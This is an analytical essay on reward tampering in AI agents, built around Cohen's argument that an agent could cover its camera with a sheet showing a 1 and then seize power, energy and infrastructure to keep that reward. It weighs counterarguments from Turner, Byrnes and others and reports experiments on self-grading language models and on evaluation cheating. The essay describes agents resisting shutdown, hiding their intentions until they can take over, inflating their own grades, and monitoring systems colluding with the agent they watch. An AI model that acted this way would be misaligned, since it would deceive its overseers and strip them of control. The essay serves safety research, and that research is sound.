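The second step treats the two possible faults as independent. If the agent suspects that one fault could spoil both tests, it learns less from the repeat and would do better to try again on another day. The agent might also come to believe that reward comes from the box except when something is in front of the camera. This hypothesis predicts that a sheet with a 1 on it will bring a reward of 1, so it leads to the same choice of actions as the proximal model. The agent only needs to know what will happen if it covers the camera, so it doesn't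 need to settle how best to describe its reward.

Very strong initial confidence in the box doesn't last long either. If the odds start at a billion to 1 in favour of the box, three such results make them even, and a fourth raises the probability of the proximal model to 99.9 per cent. An agent that confident would hardly ever choose to run the first test, but glare on four afternoons would have the same effect as four tests with a sheet of paper, if the agent could tell what the box had really shown. Designers who relied on a strong bias towards the box would also have to keep the reward channel almost free of faults.

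### Why no test can favour the box

Every reward the agent records comes through the channel. *Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that an agent has access to the world only through its sensors and can base its decisions only on what it remembers and observes. After the paper test, the only reward in the agent's memory from the moment when the box showed 0.6 is 1, because no reward of 0.6 arrived.

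The same thing happens further along the channel. Suppose the agent sends 0.3 down the wire while the camera sees 0.6. It gets 0.3, which rules out the camera as well. If it then overwrites the memory cell, it rules out the wire. Each intervention refutes the hypotheses about earlier links but not those about later ones. The agent can't refute the last hypothesis, because it would have to record a reward different from the one it recorded.

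So testing can only move the agent's beliefs about reward towards its own end of the channel. This makes the paper test consistent with the claim by Cohen and colleagues that their idealised agent can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. Although the agent can learn that reward does not follow the box, it can't learn that reward follows the box rather than some message about the box.

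When an interviewer on Hear This Idea asked where the reward was really coming from, Cohen answered that the two models are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. So the agent has not been mistaken about its reward all along. If neither the agent nor an accident ever interfered with the camera, the agent could believe for its whole life that its reward came from the box and never make a false prediction.

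The agent would not dismiss the 1 as a false report of a real reward of 0.6, because its program treats whatever number arrives as the reward. To dismiss it, the agent would need a different program, one that treated the arriving number as evidence about the box. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses an extreme version of this idea, in which two states carry different rewards but look exactly the same, so no experiment can show whether the reward in a given round was 0 or 1. Here, the agent could walk round the sheet of paper and read the box, but that would tell it only what the box shows, not that this number is the one to maximise.

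## Why would covering the camera lead to a conflict with people?

An agent that has taped a sheet with a 1 on it in front of its camera gets the highest possible reward, but it could still lose that reward. The tape could fail, a cleaner could take the sheet down, or the developers could switch the machine off. The University of Oxford summary compares such an agent to a heroin addict, except that the reward would not impair its thinking, so it could still plan as well as before.

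### Why more protection is always worth having

An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that the agent could just seal itself in with its pieces of paper and keep people out. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" In his example, the agent can raise the probability of getting maximal reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, and he expects it to take whatever actions achieve this increase.

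Suppose that an interruption would cost the agent all of its future reward, and that $\varepsilon$ is the probability of one. Over $N$ steps at a reward of 1 each, the expected total is $N(1-\varepsilon)$, so the improvement in Cohen's example adds

$$N \times (10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) = 9 \times 10^{-7} N$$

This is less than a millionth of the total. But if the total is a million years of maximal reward, it comes to about eleven months, and the agent gives up nothing it cares about by building a comet defence. Cohen notes that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, and that it is unclear how to build this into an agent that picks actions to maximise reward. Energy matters to the agent only because a joule used on one kind of protection is not available for another. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but the penalty would reach the agent through the reward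 channel, and an agent that controls the channel could remove it.

The agent would come into conflict with people because they might interfere with the camera and because they use energy. The Conversation article argues that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and would therefore compete with people for every usable joule on Earth. People could not avoid this conflict by promising to leave the camera alone, because they would still need energy to grow food.

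This argument assumes that the agent can always use more energy to make the camera safer. But extra machinery can break down, and a power station built to run a comet defence might explode next to the camera. If at some point more equipment added as much risk as it removed, the agent would stop building and might leave some energy for people. Nobody knows where that point is, and people would still be badly off if the agent took half the energy on Earth before stopping.

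Fighting people is risky too. An agent that already expects to keep its reward with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$ would not start a war it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing, unless it thought that leaving people alone was riskier. It might well think so if it were planning over a million years, but that depends on how strong it is.

### What the argument assumes about power

Cohen's argument needs two further assumptions. The fifth, as worded in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, is that if we can't conceivably find theoretical arguments that rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions. Here, the achievement is lasting control over the camera and anything that might threaten it. The sixth is that if a game can be won, a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one, which here means people.

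He gives a 15 per cent chance that the fifth assumption fails for at least a tenth of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid his argument. He gives a 5 per cent chance that the sixth fails for at least one in a hundred of these agents. He deliberately biased both numbers towards optimism.

The sixth assumption is hard to deny for an agent that is by definition capable of taking over the world. Cohen says it amounts to the claim that dangerous AI is a coherent concept. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build such an agent can accept the assumption without being worried. Cohen told Hear This Idea that building one could plausibly take another 80 years, though he doesn't find that particularly likely.

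The fifth seems to me the weaker of the two, 

because failing to prove that something is impossible is not much evidence that it is possible. The interviewer pointed out that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard. According to his essay, the agent would have to survive attempts to destroy it with conventional weapons, which means controlling the infrastructure that matters strategically. The historical failures are only modest evidence against this, since those groups faced opponents of roughly equal ability.

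Neither assumption follows from the ambiguity about reward. An agent could be certain that its reward depends only on what the camera sees and still be unable to defend the camera.

The idea that agents resist being switched off has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states with known probabilities. It concludes that an agent maximising its average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating it, "if physically possible". That condition is close to Cohen's fifth assumption, so the theorem can't be used to support that assumption. The paper also cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that researchers do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

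### What the ambiguity adds

An interviewer asked Cohen why the camera matters if almost any agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Cohen granted that even an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power, then changed the example to a person who types in how satisfied they are. An agent that ties its reward to the person's satisfaction has to consider that the person might not be satisfied if it took over the world, but one that ties its reward to the typed number can ignore this and take over the keyboard.

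A simple model helps to separate the two motives. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns a reward $r$ at each step and faces a probability $p$ per step that people shut it down for good. It can instead pay a one-off cost $C$ to take control, after which the risk is gone. The values of cooperating and of taking control are

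$$V_{\text{coop}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad V_{\text{control}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

If there is no penalty for taking control and the risk of shutdown at each step, $p$, is 1 per cent, the agent gains by taking control for any $\gamma$ above about 0.91. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would give up as much as 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it would not take control even if $p$ were 50 per cent.

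Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that the agent earns the same reward before and after. To relax both assumptions, suppose that a failed attempt gets the agent shut down for good, honest work earns 0.6 a step, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $C$ is zero. The table gives the chance of success the agent would need for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Risk of shutdown per step while cooperating | Chance of success needed if reward stays at 0.6 | Chance of success needed if the camera then sees 1 |
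|---|---|---|
| None | Never worthwhile | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 6% |

In the top row, people never switch the agent off, so an agent that gains nothing else from control has no reason to fight them. The agent that has learned to cover its camera does have a reason, because people would otherwise keep the camera pointed at the box. In the bottom row, the fear of shutdown does nearly all the work and the ambiguity hardly matters. (An agent that believed in the box might also earn more than 0.6 after taking control, but only by making the world better.)

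The risk of shutdown also depends on what people expect. Saklakov argues that if an agent would lose nothing by taking control, and both sides know this, there can be no stable peace because people would try to shut the agent down first. Their suspicion moves the agent to a lower row of the table, where it will accept worse odds.

Thorstad (2024) thinks in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that arguments of this kind often prove too little. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Showing that power is useful to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

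Cohen does argue for that last step, on the grounds that more protection always adds a little expected reward. His agent ranks its actions only by expected reward, so it has no other value to weigh against that gain. Thorstad observes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, but an agent like Cohen's could know that taking the world's energy was wrong and still take it. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the assumption that a real system would be this kind of agent. He finds it odd to assume a system is sophisticated enough to defeat humanity but model its motives with simple reinforcement learning, when training may give it a much richer set of internal goals.

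### Could the agent settle for something easier?

One of the interviewers thought the agent would first write a 1 into its own memory cell, since that looks much easier than building a comet defence. Cohen's answer depends on which model of reward the agent holds. If it thinks reward equals the number the camera sees, it has no reason to change its code, because doing so doesn't raise that number. If it thinks reward equals the number in the memory cell, it has a reason to set the cell to 1, but it also expects people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep the cell at 1, it has to protect the computer, which leads to the same conflict with people over a different piece of hardware.

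He added that an agent already extremely sure of maximal reward would be wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart. The other interviewer compared this to doing brain surgery on yourself. The first interviewer was not persuaded, since changing a line of code seems to take less skill than taking over the world. He may be right about some agents. One that planned badly might take the easy reward and get caught, which would at least warn its developers.

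The interviewers also asked about milder kinds of self-modification. The agent could edit itself to trust the box again, but Cohen thinks it would expect to lose reward by discarding a hypothesis that its experience gave it no reason to reject. It could also erase its memories of low rewards to raise its average, but he knows of no model that both fits the agent's past data and implies that doing this would maximise reward.

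Putting a ceiling on reward doesn't make the agent stop either. The reward in the scenario already has a ceiling of 1, and the agent in Cohen's comet example has reached it, but it can still increase the probability of staying there. Maximising average reward instead of total reward leads to basically the same behaviour, according to Cohen.

Discounting can make a real difference. With one reward a second and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward a day from now has a weight of about $3 \times 10^{-38}$. Such an agent would not give up any noticeable reward today for a fortress it could finish tomorrow. For a reward a year away to count half as much as one now, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99999998. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he describes.

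### Would other AI systems hold it in check?

Developers might put other AI systems in charge of watching the agent. Cohen thinks systems no more capable than people would make little difference in a conflict between people and the agent. Systems much more capable than people, if they also plan over the long term for reward, would tamper with their own reward channels if they could. The most advanced agent could then offer to run a program that takes over the world and gives all of them maximal reward forever. The monitoring systems would only have to keep quiet, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

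Cohen expects much the same of two equally capable agents that can't defeat each other. One comet defence can protect both of their reward channels, so they would do better to share it than to fight, and people would be left out. When the interviewer proposed rewarding one agent for thwarting the other, Cohen called the situation very unstable. He imagines the two agents acting mainly by showing text to people. If one agent convinced its readers that the other meant them harm, the other would immediately lose most of its influence.

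The offer to the guards is less obviously attractive than Cohen suggests. If the strongest agent can always use more energy to protect its own camera, it has a reason to stop spending energy on the guards' rewards, and after the takeover nobody could make it keep its promise. A guard that earns 0.95 a step for honest reports, expects to keep doing so, and would get nothing if the promise were broken should accept only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of getting the promised reward. Developers could make betrayal less tempting by rewarding guards well for honest reports. But they would still be relying on distrust between machines that are all more capable than they are, and those machines would need less trust to share a defence against comets than to rely on a promise.

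### What a weaker agent would do

An interviewer asked whether somewhat less advanced agents might cause similar but smaller disasters. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that can't take over the world gets shut off if it does anything that looks bad. If he is right, an agent that plans well, has a long horizon and knows that people can still stop it won't tamper openly.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that recognizes it could tamper later has a reason to preserve itself now, hide its intentions and gather power until it has a workable plan for taking over. Until then, it might pursue its ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

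All this requires the agent to judge its own position well. An agent that overrated its chances might tamper too early. So might an agent with a horizon so short that it could collect the reward before anyone reacted. A developer who caught either agent would have evidence that AI systems tamper with reward, but not that a system could win the contest Cohen describes.

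## Do trained agents seek reward at all?

Cohen's argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions to make its reward high. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training with rewards does not generally produce such an agent. Alex Turner says he did a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that it does, a claim he thinks many textbooks assert with little or no evidence.

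He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the displayed-number scenario, a reward optimiser would prefer a neglected world and a sheet of paper with a 1 on it to a thriving world and a low reading. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

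In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a learned world model. Much of the disagreement with Cohen arises because Cohen usually has a planner in mind.

### How reward changes a network

In a policy-gradient method, the agent acts, and a training program then adjusts its network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, changes the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

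$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest. The return $G_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, sets how far the program moves the network in that direction, and $\alpha$ scales every step. The program therefore uses reward to change the network after it has acted. The formula doesn't require the network to receive reward as an input, predict it or seek it.

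An interviewer on Hear This Idea compared this to dog breeding. A breeder who always breeds from the best of ten puppies may end up with excellent dogs, even though none of them knows the criteria.

Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. When you take a bite, the taste releases reward in your brain. Credit assignment, the process that works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward, makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. You might have thought that the pizza shop was nearby, or that it would be fun to see your friends. Neither thought is about reward, so the meal doesn't make you want reward.

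But suppose you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Credit assignment would then strengthen that thought, making you a little more like someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this could lead to wireheading. He thinks the most direct way to become a reward optimiser is to already make some decisions for the sake of reward. Even then, some of the credit would go to thoughts about the street and the menu.

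Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and the robot eventually works out that the button changes its network. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want this, since its training has strengthened thoughts about trash.

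Why wouldn't the robot have learned early on to put trash away because this leads to reward? Turner replies that if the training room had blue walls, one could just as well ask why the robot hadn't learned to put trash away because this leads to blue walls. The comparison seems unfair. Keeping track of reward can help the robot choose an action, but keeping track of the walls' colour can't, because they stay blue whatever it does.

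### What the policy learns from the box

Suppose the agent has spent years repairing water pumps and organising vaccinations, and the number on the box has risen each time it did this well. The camera's picture has always shown the same number as the box. Every update therefore strengthened whatever in the network led to this work. That could have been something like a concern for clean water, a habit of doing whatever raises the number in the camera's picture, or a prediction about the memory cell. If all of these led to the same actions, they earned the same return.

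Cohen uses this history to show that the agent can't tell which of two hypotheses about its reward is true. Turner doesn't think the history shows that the agent has any hypothesis about its reward. He expects training to strengthen the computations that produced the rewarded actions, and a network that is repairing a pump will mostly be processing information about the pump.

The policy could also fail to learn that covering the camera pays. Suppose that covering it earns 1, that honest work earns 0.6, and that a single number $z$ in the network sets the probability $p$ of covering it, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average push that training gives to $z$ is proportional to

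$$\frac{d}{dz}\Big[\,p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0.6\,\Big] = 0.4\,p\,(1-p)$$

If the policy covers the camera half the time, the push toward covering it is 0.1. If it covers the camera one time in a million, the push is about 250,000 times weaker, because the policy so rarely takes the action that yields the extra reward. Training could run for a very long time without teaching the agent the action that yields the most reward.

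Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks they don't apply to agents in the real world. Value iteration, for instance, keeps an estimate of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, its value eventually reaches your current state, and you go and get it. People don't behave like this, because learning from experience doesn't force them to try every drug. Turner expects a sensible agent to avoid exploring wireheading for the same reason.

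An agent might still hit the button by accident early in training. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. He expects that by then the agent will want the trash put away and will see that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer puts trash away. He is predicting the order in which an agent acquires its goals and its understanding, and he says he holds his model of that order weakly.

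### An agent that has to read its score

When the interviewer put Turner's view to Cohen, Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward" and returning to his example of a series of unfamiliar video games. To learn what counts as success in each game, the agent has to observe something while it plays, such as the score, and treat it as information about what to do. The agent can interfere with the physical process that delivers this observation. Cohen and colleagues likewise built their 2022 analysis around an idealised agent that "makes observations that inform it about its goal".

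Policy-gradient training can produce an agent that seeks reward. Suppose a network without memory is trained on a machine with two levers, where only the left one gives reward. It learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so even if the right one starts giving reward after training ends. If developers instead train a network on thousands of machines where the rewarding lever varies, and give it a record of its recent rewards as an input, it learns to try a lever and switch if it gets no reward. It will keep doing this after the developers stop training it, because it responds to the rewards in that record.

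Suppose somebody adds a third lever that pays nothing and instead writes a payout into the record. If the second network tries this lever, it will probably keep pulling it. It would then be choosing reward without the task, as in Turner's definition, though it might contain nothing like a wish for reward. The first network would never detect the change to the record.

Agents that keep learning after deployment differ in a similar way from agents that don't. Suppose an agent accidentally blocks the camera with a sheet showing a 1 and receives a high reward. An agent that still updates on its rewards becomes a bit more likely to do this again, while a fixed policy that ignores its reward doesn't change. Cohen grants that some agents don't see reward after deployment, but he expects this to limit their usefulness.

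Cohen's reply does not rule out an agent that treats its score as evidence about what people want, much as a driver treats the fuel gauge as evidence about the tank. Such an agent would gain nothing by forging its score, just as the driver has no reason to paint the needle at "full". In games where nobody can forge the score, it would earn exactly as much reward as an agent that wanted a high score. Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is verbal. To him, saying that an agent believes its reward comes from winning at chess means the same as saying that it just wants to win at chess. He prefers the first wording because it draws attention to the huge inductive bias that such an agent would need.

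An agent seeks reward if its designers program it to predict the reward of each plan and carry out the plan with the highest prediction. Turner agrees that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent of this type proposed by Marcus Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors. He says that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever unless its reward were something like a constant. But he doesn't think that real systems trained by reinforcement learning come to resemble AIXI as they improve. The agent in the displayed-number scenario is much more like AIXI than like the trash robot.

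### Would better training find the reward-seekers?

Cohen also has a simpler argument. If an agent is going to maximise reward far better than any person could, he asks, "is that really going to happen without trying?" He thinks it would take tremendous evidence to overturn this argument.

Turner answers that training never selects for reward alone. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, while the box's number matches the camera's reading, selecting for high stored numbers selects equally for improving the world, so an agent that seeks high stored numbers has no advantage over one that seeks to improve the world.

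This works only while the two go together. If some training tasks contain errors in the scoring, an agent that looks for whatever scores well will beat one that does the task as intended, and training will favour it. A wide range of tasks could help it too. Turner acknowledges that thoughts about reward might gain strength from mazes and sonnets alike, while the skills for each task gain strength only from that task. (He adds that a wide range of tasks selects just as hard for agents that simply do what gets rewarded.)

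*Physics of RL* examines this possibility with a mathematical toy model. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to take over, even if it was very improbable at the start. A lower starting probability requires more diversity, and the boundary between the conditions where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. For example, if a hypothetical training program makes 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, it strengthens a habit specific to one kind 100 times, but it could strengthen a habit of asking what will score well 10,000 times. The second figure assumes that the habit carries over from one kind of task to another, which people would have to measure in real networks.

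A stronger training algorithm could also train the policy on the hypothetical data that Cohen describes, which would let the policy learn about actions that the agent almost never tries. The policy will learn to cover the camera, without ever having done so, if the algorithm's world model ties reward to what the camera sees, but it will learn to leave the camera alone if the model ties reward to the box. The ambiguity that Cohen describes would then lie in the training algorithm's prediction of reward, even if the policy itself never represented reward.

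### The comparison with evolution

Turner's main evidence against arguments from selection is human evolution. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. But people mostly care about other things, so selecting agents for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it.

Cohen told the podcast that people are fairly good, but not amazing, at passing on their genes, probably because evolution is a dumb and slow optimiser. Evolution is also still going on, and he expects that after many more generations, more people would explicitly maximise their fitness. He accepts that a training algorithm might also fail to produce anything that maximises reward if it selected policies badly, with big gaps between updates. But he expects future algorithms to discard weaker policies much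 faster than evolution has.

He also notes that evolution selects only on lives that organisms have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, even though donating is an easy way to have many children. A training algorithm with a decent world model could simulate a world with sperm banks and contraception, and prepare the policy for it in advance.

Turner needs evolution only as a counterexample to a general rule, and it remains one even if Cohen is right about better algorithms. But evolution is less useful as a guide to the agent with the camera, because that agent gets its number at every step, while nobody's brain receives a running count of their descendants. The closer human equivalent of that number may be pleasure, which people do pursue directly. Turner himself guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating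 it or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He thinks intelligent trained agents will have a weak interest in reward, but that it won't be their main motive.

### Judging a plan before trying it

Steven Byrnes takes a middle position in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agents he writes about plan, but he thinks they generally do not plan to get reward.

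He pictures the agent as a planner with desires and a little demon that edits them. The desires are the agent's value function, its learned estimate of the reward to come. The planner chooses whichever plan it finds most desirable. When an outcome brings more or less reward than the desires implied, the demon changes them to close the gap. Together the planner and the demon form a system that maximises reward, but the planner on its own pursues only what it currently desires.

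The demon can only react to rewards that have arrived. When the planner first considers covering the camera, it has to judge the idea by the desires it already has. Suppose it wants clean water and healthy children. Covering the camera would help with neither, so the planner rejects the idea, even if it understands that its stored reward would rise to 1.

A planner that desires clean water also has no reason to run the experiment with the sheet of paper. It would go on repairing pumps whatever the result, so the information has no value to it.

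One successful attempt could change this. Suppose the planner rates honest work at 0.6 and covering the camera at 0.2, but then covers the camera by accident and receives a reward of 1. If the demon closes 60% of the gap between the rating and the reward, the new rating is 0.68, and from then on the planner will cover the camera on purpose. If the demon closes only 10% of the gap, the rating rises to 0.28, and it would take seven such accidents for covering the camera to be rated above honest work.

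The demon would also have to credit the right thing. Byrnes calls it a simpleton that doesn't understand the world, and it might credit whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. If glare raises the reading while the agent is repairing a pump, the demon could make the agent keener on pumps.

Byrnes lists several factors that affect whether an agent comes to desire reward itself. One is that an early desire tends to persist if it already predicts the reward well. A child learns to like candy, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so there is no prediction error to correct and the child doesn't start to crave the signals. An agent that learned to want clean water before it learned about its memory cell would be similarly protected from coming to desire the reward itself.

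The reward signal may also come too late to get much credit, if the demon mainly credits things that happen slightly before the surprise. This would protect the memory cell better than the camera, because the picture of the number comes before the reward. There may also be a bias towards simple functions of sensory input, which would again favour the picture.

For these reasons Byrnes thinks a trained agent is more likely to have a weak wireheading drive, in which it wants more reward other things being equal, than a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. An agent with a weak drive might cover a camera if it could do so without giving up anything else it wanted, but it would be less willing to destroy everything else it cared about to defend the camera against comets.

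An agent that chooses not to cover the camera may still be unsafe. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the demon by default, because edited desires would interfere with its current ones. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope makes a similar argument about the trash robot, which would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. People could therefore lose control of the camera to an agent that doesn't care about the number it sees.

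### Other motives that fit the same training

More recent work treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could produce. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers which motives would lead a system to behave the way training most favours. Some systems might want reward on the current episode, meaning the stretch of actions that share a reward. Others might want to be the system that people end up using. Schemers would seek that influence too, but to serve some further long-term goal. A system might also be a kludge, a collection of narrower drives that together happen to score as well as possible. Turner's trash robot would be a kludge if its drives scored that well.

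If the box and the camera had always agreed, all of these systems could have earned the same reward. Their behavior would differ once they could cover the camera. A system that wanted reward on the current episode would cover it if the reward arrived before the episode ended. One that wanted people to keep using it would leave the camera alone for as long as covering the camera might get the system replaced, and so would a sensible schemer. The kludge might never think of covering the camera.

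An essay from Redwood Research gives a reason why training might produce reward-seekers rather than schemers. Both have a single goal that applies to every task, but a schemer also reasons about why reward is useful for its real goal. If training never uses this reasoning, it may disappear. The essay says this argument doesn't favor reward alone, since a desire for influence is about as simple, and that it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

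How dangerous a reward-seeker would be depends partly on what it treats as an episode. A system rewarded after one short task has no time to take over anything, while one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough. It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do where there is no reward to seek, but the essay suggests that it might carry on as though still in training.

There is now some evidence that training can push a system toward seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader. They found that a late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. This suggests that trained systems can act on beliefs about reward. However, pleasing a grader falls far short of taking control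 of the mechanism that delivers the grade, and a schemer with other goals would also want to please the grader.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people who saw o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training often found it less concerning because they thought the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". That would be reassuring only if they were right about both the motive and the length of the episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misalignment in current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, its term for motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations.

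### When would a trained agent cover the camera?

Turner's account fits an agent whose network never receives its reward and whose training has ended without ever rewarding anything like covering a camera. Filling this agent's memory cell with ones would not change its behavior. Turner is also right that calling a method reinforcement learning doesn't establish what the resulting agent wants.

If the agent keeps learning from its rewards, its good behaviour may depend on never having tampered successfully. In that case, Byrnes's picture seems the most useful, and the designers' most urgent job is to prevent the first few successful acts of tampering, including accidental ones.

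Cohen's argument applies most directly to an agent that must infer its goal from the number while it acts, and that plans by comparing explanations of where the number comes from. The agent in his scenario fits this description because the display is its only evidence of what it is supposed to achieve. Policy-gradient training could produce such an agent if the training tasks were varied enough and the agent could see its score.

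An agent built on a language model would start with a fairly good idea of what people want, so it would need the number less. It would also already know about rewards, cameras and memory cells, so credit assignment could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start of training. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how starting from a language model would change his argument.

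## What have AI systems done with their own scoring?

In a 2017 experiment, a robotic gripper did something close to Cohen's trick with the sheet of paper. Its designers wanted it to pick up an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to have a grip. Africa and Ting (2026) cite this as an example of reward hacking in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* The gripper could learn to change what the camera saw without knowing that its reward depended on a camera, because training only had to make high-scoring movements more likely.

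Cohen's agent goes much further. It works out where its reward might come from, tests the possibilities, takes control of the measurement and then neglects the job its designers gave it. Real systems may do only some of these things, so we should ask in each case whether the system altered the measurement or only exploited a poor one, whether it reasoned about the source of its score, whether it tested that reasoning, and whether it dropped the task.

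Placing the points better might have fixed the boat race, but Africa and Ting point out that a system that can manipulate its own measurement needs a different fix, an architecture that keeps the reward out of the system's control.

### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to judge their own output, for example by having a model criticise its answers and then training it on the results. This may give the model some control over its own reward. David Africa, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Hans Ting studied what happens when a model has full control of its reward.

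They begin with a short proof. Suppose an agent can always take an action $a_w$ that brings the maximum reward of 1, while an honest action $a$ brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Taking $a_w$ forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \;\geq\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

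where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. If honest work earns 0.6 a step, covering the camera is better by at least 0.4. This holds even at $\gamma = 0$, when the agent cares only about the next reward. Cohen's agent needs a long horizon because it has to pay for a test and deal with people who might stop it, and the proof leaves out both. The proof also concerns the best policy, which training may never find.

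Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying a film review as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The first two tasks have right answers. For the summaries, the true score was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

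The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and received the true score as its reward. In the Honest condition, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the true score. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade prompts were identical, so any extra grade inflation under Selfgrade should come from the grade's control over reward. Training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. Each reward was compared with a running average of recent rewards, and an answer became more likely only if its reward was above that average.

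When Llama summarised articles under Selfgrade, its reward soon rose to about 0.95, but its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, the reward and the true score were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade, but already about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade earned nothing. So control over the reward explains roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Even the 0.55 may overstate how overconfident the models were. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference, so a model could reasonably grade such a summary at 0.7 and still look overconfident beside a ROUGE score of 0.2.

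For film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. But the lower figure for reviews doesn't show that the models manipulated those grades less, because inflation can't exceed one minus the true score. A model that labels 80 per cent of reviews correctly and always gives itself a 1 has an inflation of 0.20, even though its grades carry no information.

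A model doesn't need to understand any of this to learn to inflate its grades. Turner's account of training is enough to explain the result. On summaries, at least, the models already graded themselves generously, so training had plenty of high rewards to reinforce. A policy that almost never covers its camera would rarely produce such rewards.

Africa and Ting say that Llama mostly abandoned the task under Selfgrade, while Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic but still inflated its grades. "Abandoned" may be too strong, since nothing under Selfgrade rewarded a good answer. Mistral could probably add single digits before the experiment, and training did not reward it for losing that ability.

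Keeping the grade separate from the reward removed the extra inflation. Africa and Ting caution that this may not work for a more capable model that understands what else its grades affect. If people use a model's self-assessments to decide whether to trust or deploy it, the model might inflate them even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

### Cheating in evaluations

Frontier models rarely get to set their own scores, but they often look for ways around the scoring during evaluations. An evaluation score isn't normally a reward, because nobody uses it to update the network. Cheating in an evaluation may be a habit that was rewarded in training.

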